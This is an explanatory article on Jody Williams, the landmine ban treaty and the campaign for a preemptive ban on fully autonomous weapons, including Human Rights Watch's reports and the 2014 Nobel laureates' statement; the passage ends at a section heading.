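# Jody Williams, Human Rights Watch and the Nobel Peace laureates' call for a ban on killer robots

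## What did Jody Williams and Human Rights Watch achieve against landmines?

Jody Williams is an American campaigner who shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), the coalition of non-governmental organisations she coordinated. From 2012 she worked for a second ban, on weapons that choose and attack their targets without human involvement. Her main partners were Human Rights Watch, a New York organisation that investigates abuses internationally, and the Nobel Women's Initiative, a group of women laureates she helped to found. They wanted states to ban these weapons preemptively, before anyone had fielded them. In May 2014 twenty Nobel Peace laureates endorsed the demand. In November 2026 states meeting in Geneva failed to open negotiations on a treaty.

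A fully autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Campaigners call it a "killer robot" and diplomats call it a "lethal autonomous weapons system". A remotely piloted drone is not fully autonomous, because people at a control station, perhaps thousands of kilometres away, watch the camera feed, pick the target and fire. The same aircraft would be a fully autonomous weapon if software chose the target and decided to fire.

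Adam Smith interviewed Williams for the Nobel Prize podcast *Jody Williams* (2014) and suggested that the landmine model might be the way forward with killer robots. She answered, "That's what we're doing."

### Why campaigners wanted a total ban

An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge that soldiers bury or hide. It detonates when a person touches it, without anyone aiming it, and can still go off under a farmer or a child decades after soldiers laid it. Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026) reports that some of the mines and other explosives still in the ground date from the two World Wars.

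Nobody knew how many landmines there were in the 1990s. The Norwegian Nobel Committee's *Press release* (1997) put the number at "probably over one hundred million", while Williams's *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (1999) put it at tens of millions across dozens of countries. The Feminist Majority Foundation's *Jody Williams Shares Nobel Peace Prize* (1997) estimated that mines killed or maimed 26,000 people each year.

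The demand for a ban came from organisations that worked in mined areas. Williams writes that human rights groups, refugee agencies, children's charities and medical teams all had to make huge adjustments to their programmes because of landmines. They could clear fields and fit artificial limbs, but armies kept laying more mines. Rules on careful use promised little, since a requirement to map and fence minefields protects people only while soldiers obey it and the fences stand. The groups concluded that they could solve the problem only by getting rid of the weapon. Campaigners now call this approach humanitarian disarmament, which means regulating weapons because of the harm they do to people rather than to balance power between states.

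### Building the coalition

Before she took up landmines, Williams had spent eleven years working on the wars in Central America. In El Salvador her job included providing artificial limbs for children who had lost arms and legs, according to NobelPrize.org's profile *Jody Williams*. By 1991 she was exhausted and considering what she called a straight job. Then Bobby Muller of the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and the head of medico international, a German relief organisation, asked whether she wanted to create a political movement to ban landmines. She told Smith she thought about it "for about 37 seconds".

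In 1992 those two organisations joined with Human Rights Watch and Physicians for Human Rights from the United States, Handicap International from France and the Mines Advisory Group from Britain. The six formally launched the ICBL that October. Williams was its coordinator and, according to a biography from the Women's Peace Conference, initially its only staff member.

Human Rights Watch was already documenting what mines did to civilians after wars ended, and other groups were already clearing them, but Williams told Smith that no one was bringing these people together to take political action. She came to see this as an advantage, because no established organisation had a role to protect from a newcomer. Human Rights Watch still describes itself as a co-founder of the campaign, as in its *Mines terrestres* (2026). It is hard to say how much of the later success was its own, since the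 founders worked as a coalition and the coalition got the credit, but its staff were certainly closely involved. When diplomats negotiated the treaty text in Oslo in September 1997, Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch drafted the ICBL's responses with Williams and Mary Wareham, who later coordinated the campaign against killer robots.

The ICBL grew to more than 1,000 organisations by 1997 without a secretariat or central office. Williams says this was deliberate, because without a headquarters to do the work for them, member groups had to do it themselves, each in whatever way suited its own country and mandate. Regular meetings set the common strategy, and every meeting had to end with a plan of achievable steps. Between meetings, Williams kept members informed, at first mostly by fax and telephone. She calls the popular story that email built the campaign "mythology". Most members did not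 complete the switch to email until well into 1996, and the campaign dealt with governments mainly face to face. Officials also began to come to the ICBL for information, because it often heard of developments before governments did.

At first, governments had no interest. On Williams's early visits to the United Nations missions in New York, every diplomat she met told her in effect that she was crazy and should go away. She credits a series of small national measures with changing this. In the first, within a year of the campaign's launch, Senator Patrick Leahy got Congress to halt American exports of mines, which rüffer & rub's *Peace Women* calls a highly motivating partial victory. Other countries passed laws of their own. The ICBL worked with each of them and then got them talking to one another, and those conversations led to the core group of governments that pushed for a treaty.

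### Going round the consensus rule

The Convention on Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations agreement that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, already had a protocol on mines. Its members decide by consensus, so a single state that wants to keep its mines can block any proposal. The others must then choose between no text and one weak enough for the most reluctant government to accept.

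At a review conference that ended on 3 May 1996, CCW members chose the weak text, which tightened the rules on how armies could use mines but still let armies use them. Williams calls the CCW "the one failed treaty that attempted to control landmine use".

Efforts to get round this obstacle began in Geneva that same spring. The ICBL had called on governments that said they favoured a ban to identify themselves and meet as a bloc, and several did. The first meetings were tentative, and some campaigners suspected that the governments meant to take over the process to water it down. At the third meeting, as the review conference closed, Canada offered to host pro-ban states in Ottawa that October to plan a route to a treaty.

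The states came and signed a declaration of intent. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then challenged them to negotiate a simple, unambiguous ban within one year. Even the committed governments were "horrified", Williams writes, because diplomacy does not normally work this way. But they had just publicly declared their support for a ban, and could not respectably delay once there was a deadline. The negotiations that followed are known as the Ottawa Process.

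Several things helped the campaign succeed. It made a single demand, a total ban on antipersonnel mines, which a minister could not claim to support while negotiating exceptions. It had evidence from the field and from people injured by mines, such as the Cambodian activist Tun Channareth. Small and middle-sized states organized the negotiations, and because they met outside the CCW, no great power had a veto. At the Oslo talks in September 1997, the United States pressed hard for changes to suit its own policies, and the other delegations refused with campaigners in the room. Williams says the treaty came out stronger than the draft the delegations started from, which she thinks would have been impossible under a consensus rule. That December, 121 governments signed it in Ottawa.

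Most of this account is Williams's own, and she had every reason to think well of the ICBL. But she also credits other causes. She writes that the end of the Cold War had loosened the two superpowers' hold on diplomacy, and that the treaty would have remained "a utopian dream" without governments willing to negotiate a ban.

Without a veto, no state could block the treaty, but the states that would have blocked it inside the CCW did not join it. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and South Korea all stayed out. On the day of the Nobel announcement, Williams said she would telephone President Clinton and urge him to back the treaty, which the United States has never joined. The Feminist Majority Foundation reported that she asked, "How can you be a leader if you are not part of the process?"

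### The 1997 Nobel Peace Prize

The Norwegian Nobel Committee announced the prize on 10 October 1997, after the Oslo talks but before any government had signed the treaty. It split the prize equally between the ICBL and Williams. The Committee said that they had changed a ban "from a vision to a feasible reality" within a few years, and that the treaty was to a considerable extent the result of their work. It singled out the combination of a broad popular network with the governments of "several small and medium-sized countries".

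The Committee also described the Ottawa Process as a possible "model for similar processes in the future", one that could prove "of decisive importance" to disarmament and peace. In 1997 this was a hope based on a single case. A second followed in 2008, when states agreed the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The Mines Advisory Group (MAG, 2026) says that the landmine treaty inspired this convention. Goose also helped lead the coalition that campaigned for it. Williams told Smith that the Ottawa model was "in many ways" more important than the landmine treaty itself.

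### What the Mine Ban Treaty has done

The Mine Ban Treaty, also called the Ottawa Convention, became binding law on 1 March 1999. It prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. Each member must destroy its stocks within four years and clear its territory of mines within ten.

States have made the most progress on their promise to destroy stockpiled mines. Ninety-four have finished, destroying more than 55 million mines in all, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), a summary of the ICBL's annual survey. Clearing mines from the ground is slower than destroying stockpiles, which were kept in warehouses and were easy to find and count. In 2025, clearance teams worldwide destroyed 115,453 mines and cleared about 163 square kilometres of land, 95% of it in member states, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

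Mines from the wars of the 1990s had contaminated more than a fifth of Croatia. Human Rights Watch's *Mine Ban Treaty Achieves Progress Amid Challenges* (2026) reports that removing them took 30 years and US$1.38 billion. When Croatia declared itself mine-free in March 2026, it became the 32nd treaty member to complete its clearance, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Croatia Completes Mine Clearance Obligation Under Landmark Landmine Treaty* (2026). Landmine Monitor found that 32 members still had mines to clear in 2025, and that 26 of them had been clearing mines for 20 years or more.

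The treaty's effect on casualties is harder to judge. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, compared with the 1997 estimate of 26,000 a year. The two figures aren't properly comparable, because the newer one counts recorded cases and includes victims of other unexploded weapons, though a fall that large would be expected if the treaty had worked. The recent trend is also upwards, with the 2025 total 10% higher than 2024's, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). Myanmar, which never joined the treaty, had more casualties than any other country.

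The treaty has 162 members, even after Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew. Campaigners long argued that it also restrained countries outside it by making the weapon shameful. In 2014 Williams told Smith that states which hadn't signed "pretty much obey it", and she named the United States, China and Russia. This is no longer true of Russia or the United States. Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since its invasion of February 2022, and in late 2024 the United States announced two transfers of mines to Ukraine, which Landmine Monitor describes as an apparent reversal of the 1992 export moratorium. For years the stigma kept nearly all governments from using mines openly, but it did not prevent their use in a large war between Ukraine, a treaty member, and Russia, a great power outside the treaty.

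### The Nobel Women's Initiative

The Nobel Peace Prize gave Williams access that diplomats could deny her in 1991. In 2006 she and five other women who had won the prize founded the Nobel Women's Initiative to make use of their status as laureates. The others were Shirin Ebadi of Iran, Wangari Maathai of Kenya, Rigoberta Menchú of Guatemala, and Mairead Maguire and Betty Williams of Northern Ireland. Aung San Suu Kyi, the only other living woman who had won the prize, was under house arrest in Myanmar and became an honorary member after her release in 2010. Jody Williams chaired the organisation, which had its office in Ottawa.

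She explained to Smith that enough women laureates were alive at one time to be "something of a force", and that a laureate has influence with the public and access to officials that a local women's group does not. The initiative uses both to support women's organisations working for peace, justice and equality. It took a delegation, mostly of women from the United States, to the Democratic Republic of Congo to meet groups fighting sexual violence in war. It then went to Nairobi to plan with partner organisations from across Africa ahead of a summit on the subject that the British foreign secretary was to host. The initiative also helped start an international campaign against rape in conflict.

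It is hard to establish whether any of this changed what governments did, and Williams did not try to. She told Smith that the initiative's impact was significant but could not be measured, and that she judged it by the emails from women's groups thanking the laureates for standing with them. She also said it was the first time she had felt thrilled to have the prize.

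## How did the campaign against killer robots begin?

Academics first called for a ban on killer robots, and disarmament organisations ignored them for most of a decade. In 2002 the physicists Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud proposed a "prohibition of autonomous 'killer robots'", according to E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots*. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, took up the subject in 2007. He had no campaigning experience and began by asking governments to negotiate a global code of conduct, according to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen's *'Targeting Lethal Weapons'* (2019), a study of how disarmament campaigns start.

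Sharkey (2009) thought cost would push armies towards autonomous robots. Remotely controlled machines need many support staff, and one soldier can't steer several of them at once. American planners wanted a single soldier to be able to launch a large robot attack from the ground and the air, so the robots would have to operate with less human control. But no robot had sensors that could tell combatants from innocent people.

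In 2009 Sharkey, Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). They looked for support from the big organisations, but Human Rights Watch and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, both turned the issue down as "too science-fiction", according to research by the political scientist Charli Carpenter that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen cite. Richard Moyes, a British campaigner against cluster bombs, had shown interest in a ban in March 2008 but found little support within his organisation, Action on Armed Violence. The experts hadn't settled on what to ask for. At a Berlin workshop in September 2010 they were discussing both regulation and a ban, according to Mariner's *When Machines Kill* (2010).

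### From a planning memo to a public report

Williams called for a ban on killer robots in spring 2011, when no non-governmental organisation had the issue formally on its agenda. She did so near the end of *Borderless Battlefield* (2011), an article that mostly attacks the CIA's drone strikes. An ethics professor at the US Naval Academy had told Congress that unmanned systems required better informed and better monitored decision makers. Williams thought this inadequate for weapons with no person in control, and wrote, "Such weapons should be banned outright." She wanted the ban in place before companies could sell the weapons around the world and start an arms race.

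Mary Wareham told Collective 20, a group of writers, that killer robots had been on the Human Rights Watch Arms Division's list for years, but that staff lacked the time and money to work on them. The subject appeared in an internal planning memo in October 2011. Wareham told Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen that colleagues passed the memo around for about a year "with no particular urgency".

On 5 March 2012 Article 36 became the first non-governmental organisation to call publicly for a ban. Moyes and Thomas Nash, another veteran of the cluster bomb campaign, had founded this small British group the year before. Human Rights Watch began its own research soon afterwards. On 19 November 2012 Human Rights Watch (2012) published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

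### The arguments in *Losing Humanity*

Bonnie Docherty, who worked for both organisations, wrote the report and Steve Goose edited it. She sorted robotic weapons by their level of human involvement. A weapon with a human "in the loop" fires only on command. One with a human "on the loop" selects and attacks targets while an operator watches and can override it. One with a human "out of the loop" operates without human intervention. Docherty counted the last group as fully autonomous, along with any weapon whose operator has too little time or attention to supervise it, as when one person oversees a swarm of dozens of aircraft.

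No such weapon existed yet, though some experts expected one within 20 to 30 years. Docherty pointed to precursors such as the sentry robots that South Korea was testing on its border with the North. The robots could detect a person two miles away in daylight but needed a human command to fire. An engineering journal had reported that they also had an automatic mode.

The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish combatants from civilians. Many fighters in recent wars have worn no uniform, so soldiers must judge people by their behaviour and apparent intentions. Docherty gave the example of two children playing with toy guns near a soldier as their frightened mother runs up, shouting at them to stop. A human would probably recognise her fear and see that the children were only playing. A robot might detect two armed people and a third rushing towards it, and open fire.

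An attack is also unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had proposed software called an "ethical governor" to apply this rule. It would first check an attack against a set of yes-or-no prohibitions. If the attack passed, an algorithm would weigh the probable harm to civilians against the military value of the target. Docherty replied that no formula could weigh them, because the law relies on the judgement of a reasonable commander in the circumstances. An aircraft that found an enemy leader in a city would have to determine how many civilian deaths killing him could justify, and might have to do so again if a school bus drove into view.

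Arkin thought robots might obey the law better than people do because they don't feel fear or anger. Docherty agreed that this had some merit, but argued that emotion also restrains people. A soldier who could lawfully shoot a child pointing a gun might think of his own children and try to capture the child instead. Troops may also refuse to fire on their own people, which a dictator with an army of robots would not have to worry about.

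Another problem was whom to punish after an unlawful killing. A commander would be responsible if he knew that the robot might commit a crime and recklessly deployed it, but he often could not have foreseen what it would do. A programmer would rarely have intended the killing, which criminal liability would require. Victims could in theory sue the manufacturer, but many would be poor, displaced and living in another country. Destroying the robot would not satisfy them or deter other robots.

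Human Rights Watch concluded that states should ban developing, producing or using these weapons, both by treaty and in national law. A reader of the political science blog Duck of Minerva, who also opposed robotic warfare, thought the report gave the wrong reasons. He complained of "unsupported assertions about what machines can't do", and pointed out that the law permits some civilian deaths. If a robot caused no more of them than the alternatives, the case for a ban would fail. He preferred to argue that people have a right not to be killed on a machine's decision. He had a point about distinction and proportionality, where Docherty's case depended on a forecast about technology. Her argument about accountability is stronger, because even a very accurate weapon will sometimes kill the wrong person.

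### What Williams contributed, and where the name came from

In the report's acknowledgments, Human Rights Watch thanks Williams "for encouraging us to undertake work on this issue" and for helpful comments. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, Wareham told them in 2017 that Williams had commented extensively on the report and had coined the term "killer robots".

Williams did not coin the phrase "killer robots". Altmann and Gubrud had used it in 2002, and in 2009 Sharkey published a newspaper article called "March of the Killer Robots" and the political scientist Armin Krishnan a book called *Killer Robots*. Williams cites Sharkey's article in a footnote to *Borderless Battlefield*, the only place in her article where the phrase occurs. In the text she writes of "autonomous war machines" and "attack and kill robotic weapons". Wareham may have meant that Williams proposed the phrase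 as the campaign's name, which is quite possible, but nothing else on record confirms it.

### Presenting the report with a laureate

The day after publication, Goose and Williams appeared together on the American news programme Democracy Now! (2012). The presenter, Amy Goodman, summarised the report's main findings, then introduced Goose as the head of the division that had released the report and Williams as a Nobel Peace Prize winner.

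In Truthout's transcript, *Killer Robots*, Williams first explained in plain terms how killer robots differ from drones. Goose then listed the countries doing research, explained how programmers would give a robot sensors and "an algorithm of choices", and said that most roboticists expected the weapons in ten to thirty years.

Goodman then played a clip of Tom Standage of *The Economist*, who suggested that programmers could make robot soldiers incapable of rape or of burning villages. She put this to Williams, who answered that robots cannot feel compassion and that Americans would go to war more easily if their soldiers didn't have to face death. These are serious objections, but they don't refute Standage's point, since a machine that can't feel compassion can't feel rage either. Goodman also played a clip of Sharkey saying that a robot could not tell a little girl holding out an ice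 cream from someone pointing a rifle. That example is less convincing now because image-recognition software can often tell the two objects apart, though recognising a rifle doesn't establish what the person holding it intends.

Williams was most useful when Goodman asked about landmines, because she had helped to win a ban on them. She said that the new campaign would be "very similar". Truthout's introduction describes her as "joining with Human Rights Watch", although she had earlier urged the organisation to take up the issue. She and Goose are married, which nobody mentioned on air.

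### The New York meeting and the London launch

Williams told Goodman that organisations were forming a steering committee. Seven of them had already agreed to do so at a meeting in New York a month earlier.

Accounts of this meeting differ. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen date it to 17 November 2012, two days before the report came out, and don't list the Nobel Women's Initiative among those present. The campaigners gave the date as 19 October in their launch press release, Mines Action Canada's *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2013). Wareham also gave October in a statement to the United Nations for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015). The campaigners' date is more reliable because they published it only six months after the meeting.

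According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' history of its first year, the seven founding organisations were Human Rights Watch, Article 36, ICRAC, the Nobel Women's Initiative, Mines Action Canada, the Dutch peace group IKV Pax Christi and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' disarmament organisation. The Association for Aid and Relief, Japan and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom joined soon afterwards, bringing the steering committee to nine. A host of the Nobel Prize podcast *Jody Williams* later described the campaign as one "she started with her husband". That gives the couple too much credit, even if both were involved from the beginning.

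On 22 April 2013 the committee held a conference in London for 60 people from 33 organisations. Laura Boillot of Article 36 opened it by calling the day "exciting and historic", according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2013). The campaign launched publicly on 23 April, when a friendly-looking robot handed out bumper stickers in Parliament Square. It demanded a preemptive and comprehensive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Wareham became the campaign's coordinator. She had helped Williams coordinate the ICBL in 1996 and 1997, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mary Wareham*.

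The press release named Williams first among the campaign's spokespeople. She said that letting machines make life-or-death decisions on the battlefield "crosses a fundamental moral line". Sharkey, whose role was to keep the scientific claims realistic, assured reporters that the weapons were not "self-willed 'Terminator'-style robots". Paul Hannon of Mines Action Canada said the lesson of landmines was not to wait for a global crisis before acting. States had set a precedent for acting early in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely.

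### Two explanations for why the issue took off

Carpenter argues that a few powerful organisations act as gatekeepers. Smaller groups can press an issue for years, but others join only after Human Rights Watch or the ICRC adopts it. She had followed autonomous weapons since 2007, along with several other issues, for a book on why campaigners take up some causes and neglect others. She mapped the links between organisations' websites to find out which groups were central. She found that, as of 2009, autonomous weapons had no prominence among disarmament groups, and she used the absence of a campaign as a case study. On the day *Losing Humanity* came out, she predicted on Duck of Minerva that the issue would move to the centre of the humanitarian disarmament agenda.

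That prediction came true, and she also paid attention to causes that never got a campaign. Both count in her favour. But the timing is a problem for her account. In World Politics Review's *The Politics of Advocacy*, she writes that nine organisations joined the steering committee within a month of the report. Seven of them had already agreed to form the committee in October, so the published report cannot have drawn those seven in, though Human Rights Watch's private decision to take part might have.

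Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen think that individuals matter more than Carpenter allows. They compared six disarmament campaigns, from landmines to killer robots, using an analysis of website links, interviews, campaign documents and the career histories of the people involved. They repeatedly found the same small group in senior positions. Goose, Williams, Wareham, Moyes and Nash had all worked on landmines or cluster bombs. The authors argue that such people look for new issues that suit their existing skills and contacts, and that organisations compete to define an issue before others do. On this view, Article 36's call for a ban in March 2012 pushed Human Rights Watch to act on a memo it had neglected.

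They also dispute one of Carpenter's turning points, a speech in September 2011 by the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger. Carpenter thinks the speech made autonomous weapons a legitimate concern for disarmament groups. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen point out that in the speech, which did not call for a ban, Kellenberger said nobody had yet weaponised such systems and asked his audience to consider whether the systems might reduce civilian casualties.

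There is strong evidence for a shared professional network but weaker evidence for rivalry. Human Rights Watch wrote its memo five months before Article 36 spoke out, and Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen quote nobody at Human Rights Watch who says that Article 36 forced it to act. Wareham's own explanation was a lack of time and resources. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen also suggest that Human Rights Watch moved early so that its demand for a ban would prevail over ICRAC's preference for regulation. But ICRAC was at the founding meeting, and the launch press release lists it as supporting a ban. All six campaigns in the study got started, so comparing them can't show why other issues failed to attract a campaign.

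The two explanations are compatible. A network of old colleagues could have brought the issue into Human Rights Watch, and the organisation's reputation could then have brought in everyone else. Williams fits this version well, since she had called for a ban months before the memo and had encouraged Human Rights Watch to work on one. The date of that encouragement is missing. If she gave it before October 2011, she may have been the reason the memo included killer robots.

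## What did the Nobel laureates say in 2014, and how was it used?

On 12 May 2014, twenty Nobel Peace laureates (fourteen people and six organisations) endorsed the campaign's demand for a preemptive ban on killer robots. The Nobel Women's Initiative published their joint statement from Ottawa with a press release, *Nobel Peace Laureates Call For Preemptive Ban on "Killer Robots"* (2014). The next morning, diplomats from more than 80 countries met in Geneva for the first CCW talks on autonomous weapons.

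The statement cannot have caused those talks, because CCW members had agreed to them on 15 November 2013. They did so at an annual meeting where a single objection would have blocked the decision, as Wareham recounts in *Report on Activities* (2014), the campaign's record of the Geneva week. France's ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, chaired both the annual meeting and the talks. The laureates could still hope to influence how diplomats and the press understood the subject.

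### The arguments in the statement

The laureates stated their moral objection in one sentence, calling it "unconscionable" to expand research on machines that could kill people without human intervention. They didn't explain why, perhaps because they thought it obvious.

The laureates wrote that over 70 countries already had drones, and that some experts expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years, while others thought it could be sooner. *Losing Humanity*, the Human Rights Watch report of November 2012, had given the same range. By April 2016 Williams had dropped it. She told Mitra (2016), in *'Machines can't make life & death decisions'*, that campaigners used to put the weapons a couple of decades away, that roboticists had called this crazy, and that the weapons were now "essentially real".

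The laureates relied openly on Human Rights Watch for their arguments about the laws of war. They called its report *Losing Humanity* "very aptly entitled" and repeated its arguments about distinction, proportionality and compassion. They also cited Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, who had reported on these weapons to the Human Rights Council in May 2013. They did not mention that Heyns had recommended national moratoria, under which governments would suspend work on the weapons, rather than a permanent ban.

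The laureates also followed Human Rights Watch on accountability. They thought the obstacles to holding a commander or manufacturer responsible were "huge" and would weaken the law's power to deter later crimes.

The laureates noted that supporters of the weapons say robots do not get tired or frightened, would not have their decisions clouded by emotion, would cost less than crewed systems and could reduce military casualties. They replied that a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may go to war more readily, and that civilians would then bear more of the fighting. Nils Melzer, a lawyer at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, told the Geneva meeting that any weapon can lower the attacker's risk. He was right, but this only means that the danger is not new. The laureates claimed only that robots "might" have this effect.

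The laureates also predicted an arms race, in half a sentence and without explaining how it would start. They were better placed to complain about the lack of public debate. Scientists, ethicists, lawyers and soldiers had been arguing about killer robots among themselves, while the public had hardly discussed the ethics. The twenty laureates had no special knowledge of robotics, but newspapers were likely to report what they said.

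Their list of points in the weapons' favour leaves out some roboticists' view that robots might kill fewer civilians than soldiers do.

### Ronald Arkin's case for military robots

Arkin, the roboticist who had proposed the "ethical governor", makes this case in full in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*. He begins with human soldiers, who commit war crimes out of revenge, frustration, poor training or pressure to produce a high body count. He doubts that more laws or better training will end these crimes.

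Arkin argues that a robot could do better than a human soldier, partly because it need not protect itself. A soldier who waits to find out whether an approaching figure is armed may die, so he has a reason to shoot first, whereas a commander can accept the loss of a robot that waits. Robots may also come to have better sensors than human eyes and ears, including radar that sees through walls. They also need not share the human tendency under stress to fit new information to existing beliefs, which Arkin cites as a likely reason the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Robots fighting alongside soldiers could also record and report the soldiers' crimes, which might deter them.

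Arkin concludes that armies might have a moral duty to use robots if robots could obey the laws of war better than people. He points out that Human Rights Watch had described a moral imperative to use precision-guided weapons in cities. He finds it contradictory that the same organisation wanted to ban autonomous robots before anyone had researched whether they would protect civilians.

Arkin said robots would reach this standard "not soon and not easily", and his own prototype had run only in simulation. He supported a moratorium, citing the same report by Heyns that the laureates used. In a later article he proposed using such weapons only in all-out wars between states and on narrow missions such as clearing rooms, countering snipers or guarding a perimeter.

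Arkin and Noel Sharkey debated the question on the first afternoon in Geneva. When the chair invited questions, the delegates were silent for a while before Williams spoke first. She asked Arkin when the military-industrial complex had ever created a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. She added that robots might be inevitable, but letting them make life-and-death decisions was not. Her question was effective in a debate, but it doesn't answer Arkin, since a weapon may spare civilians whatever its makers intended.

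Sharkey had a better reply, that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to tell civilians from combatants, and that no one could predict how autonomous weapons would behave against rival machines or an enemy who adapted to them. He also doubted that the weapons would stay in the hands of one careful country, and warned of mass proliferation. That warning addresses the weakest part of Arkin's case, which depends on armies using the robots only where they work well. A moratorium would deal with Sharkey's technical doubts, but once states lifted it, nothing would hold armies to the narrow missions Arkin had in mind.

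A similar exchange followed the next day's legal panel. Marco Sassòli, a law professor at the University of Geneva, had said that robots would not commit rape. Heather Roff of ICRAC, Sharkey's group, answered that rape in war is often state policy. Her point applies to other crimes too, because a robot without anger would still carry out a massacre if its government had programmed it to.

If robots one day obeyed the law better than soldiers, the laureates' argument from the laws of war would fail, but their moral objection and their fears about easier wars and an arms race would still hold. On the day the laureates published this moral objection, Human Rights Watch gave a reason why it would hold even then.

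### *Shaking the Foundations*

Human Rights Watch gives the reason in *Shaking the Foundations*, a 26-page report it wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic and released on 12 May. Human Rights Watch (2014) presented the report as the first detailed assessment of what killer robots might do if police used them.

Human rights law applies in peacetime as well as in war, and its rules on killing are generally stricter than the rules for combat. Police may use lethal force only if it is necessary to protect life, proportionate to the threat and a last resort. An officer facing an agitated man can read his tone of voice and try to talk him down, but a robot would probably do both badly. The man might also not know how to behave in front of a machine and might look threatening without meaning to. Human Rights Watch also argued that victims have a right to a remedy, which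 they would be denied if no one could be held responsible for the robot's actions.

Its argument about dignity is the one relevant to the laureates' word "unconscionable". Every person has a worth that deserves respect, and a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what losing it means. Letting a machine decide to kill someone therefore violates that person's dignity. Better sensors would not change this, so the argument doesn't depend on a forecast about technology, whereas much of *Losing Humanity* did.

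The American delegation in Geneva maintained that weapons are tools and that people remain responsible for deciding when and where to use them. On that view, a robot doesn't decide to kill any more than a guided missile does. The disagreement is about what a commander decides when he sends out a robot to find its own targets. He has chosen to use force in a certain place, but he has not considered the particular person the robot will shoot, and Human Rights Watch thinks somebody must consider that person.

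### Who signed

Six of the fourteen individuals belonged to the Nobel Women's Initiative: Jody Williams (1997), Mairead Maguire (1976), Rigoberta Menchú (1992), Shirin Ebadi (2003), Leymah Gbowee of Liberia (2011) and Tawakkol Karman of Yemen (2011). Four were former presidents: Poland's Lech Wałęsa (1983), Costa Rica's Óscar Arias (1987), South Africa's F.W. de Klerk (1993) and Timor-Leste's José Ramos-Horta (1996). The others were Archbishop Desmond Tutu of South Africa (1984), the Argentine activist Adolfo Pérez Esquivel (1980), the Northern Irish politician John Hume (1998) and the Bangladeshi economist Muhammad Yunus (2006).

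The six organisations were the ICBL, Amnesty International, the American Friends Service Committee, the International Peace Bureau, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War and the Pugwash Conferences. Jayantha Dhanapala, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, signed for Pugwash as its president.

Many of the signatories already supported the campaign. The Nobel Women's Initiative and Pugwash, which account for seven of the twenty, both sat on its steering committee, and Williams had once coordinated the ICBL. The eight men from outside the initiative are better evidence that support had spread. Barack Obama, who was US president at the time and had won the prize in 2009, did not sign, and neither did the ICRC, which has won it three times.

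A month later, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported in *Nobel laureates call for killer robots ban* (2014) that "more than 20" laureates had endorsed the statement. The only new name in that post is Betty Williams, who shared the 1976 prize with Maguire and brings the total to 21. The campaign did not say when she had signed.

### Using the statement in Geneva and after

The campaign's press release, *Time for international action on killer robots* (2014), combined the laureates' statement with the new report and called on states to commit to drafting new law. It quoted Williams first, as a Nobel Peace laureate, then the joint statement, then Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch on the right to life and dignity. The American news site Common Dreams (2014) opened its story with the word "unconscionable". In Canada, Global News' *Nobel Peace Prize laureates add support to ban on 'killer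 robots'* named Williams, Tutu and de Klerk, and said that Arkin would argue the other side.

Michael Møller, the acting head of the United Nations in Geneva, opened the talks on 13 May. In his speech, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2014), he credited the campaign with bringing the issue to governments and singled out two of its leaders, Williams and Dhanapala, who had both signed the statement released the day before. Williams then delivered the statement to the delegates in her own remarks.

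Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for a ban that week. Most states that spoke preferred to discuss keeping "meaningful human control", the requirement that a person makes the decisions that matter in an attack. The campaign in June and Human Rights Watch (2014) in August both reported that the laureates had called for a ban on weapons that attack without meaningful human control. The laureates had instead written of weapons that select and attack targets "on their own". This is narrower, because a weapon whose targets a person approves in half a second without looking properly is not acting on its own, but is hardly under meaningful human control.

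Human Rights Watch wrote the August article for the centenary of the First World War. The article quoted the laureates only on the danger that robots would make war easier, alongside similar concerns from governments. It cited doubts about the technology from 272 engineers and scientists who had signed a statement by ICRAC.

The coalition used the laureates differently, citing their number rather than their arguments. On 13 November 2014 it addressed the CCW's annual meeting, where states had to decide whether to continue the talks. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Statement to the CCW annual meeting, 13-14 November* (2014) listed twenty Nobel Peace laureates first among supporters, followed by scientists, the robotics industry, faith leaders, academics and the public. Wareham worked for Human Rights Watch while coordinating the coalition, so the two should not be treated as entirely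 separate.

### Eighteen experts and no women

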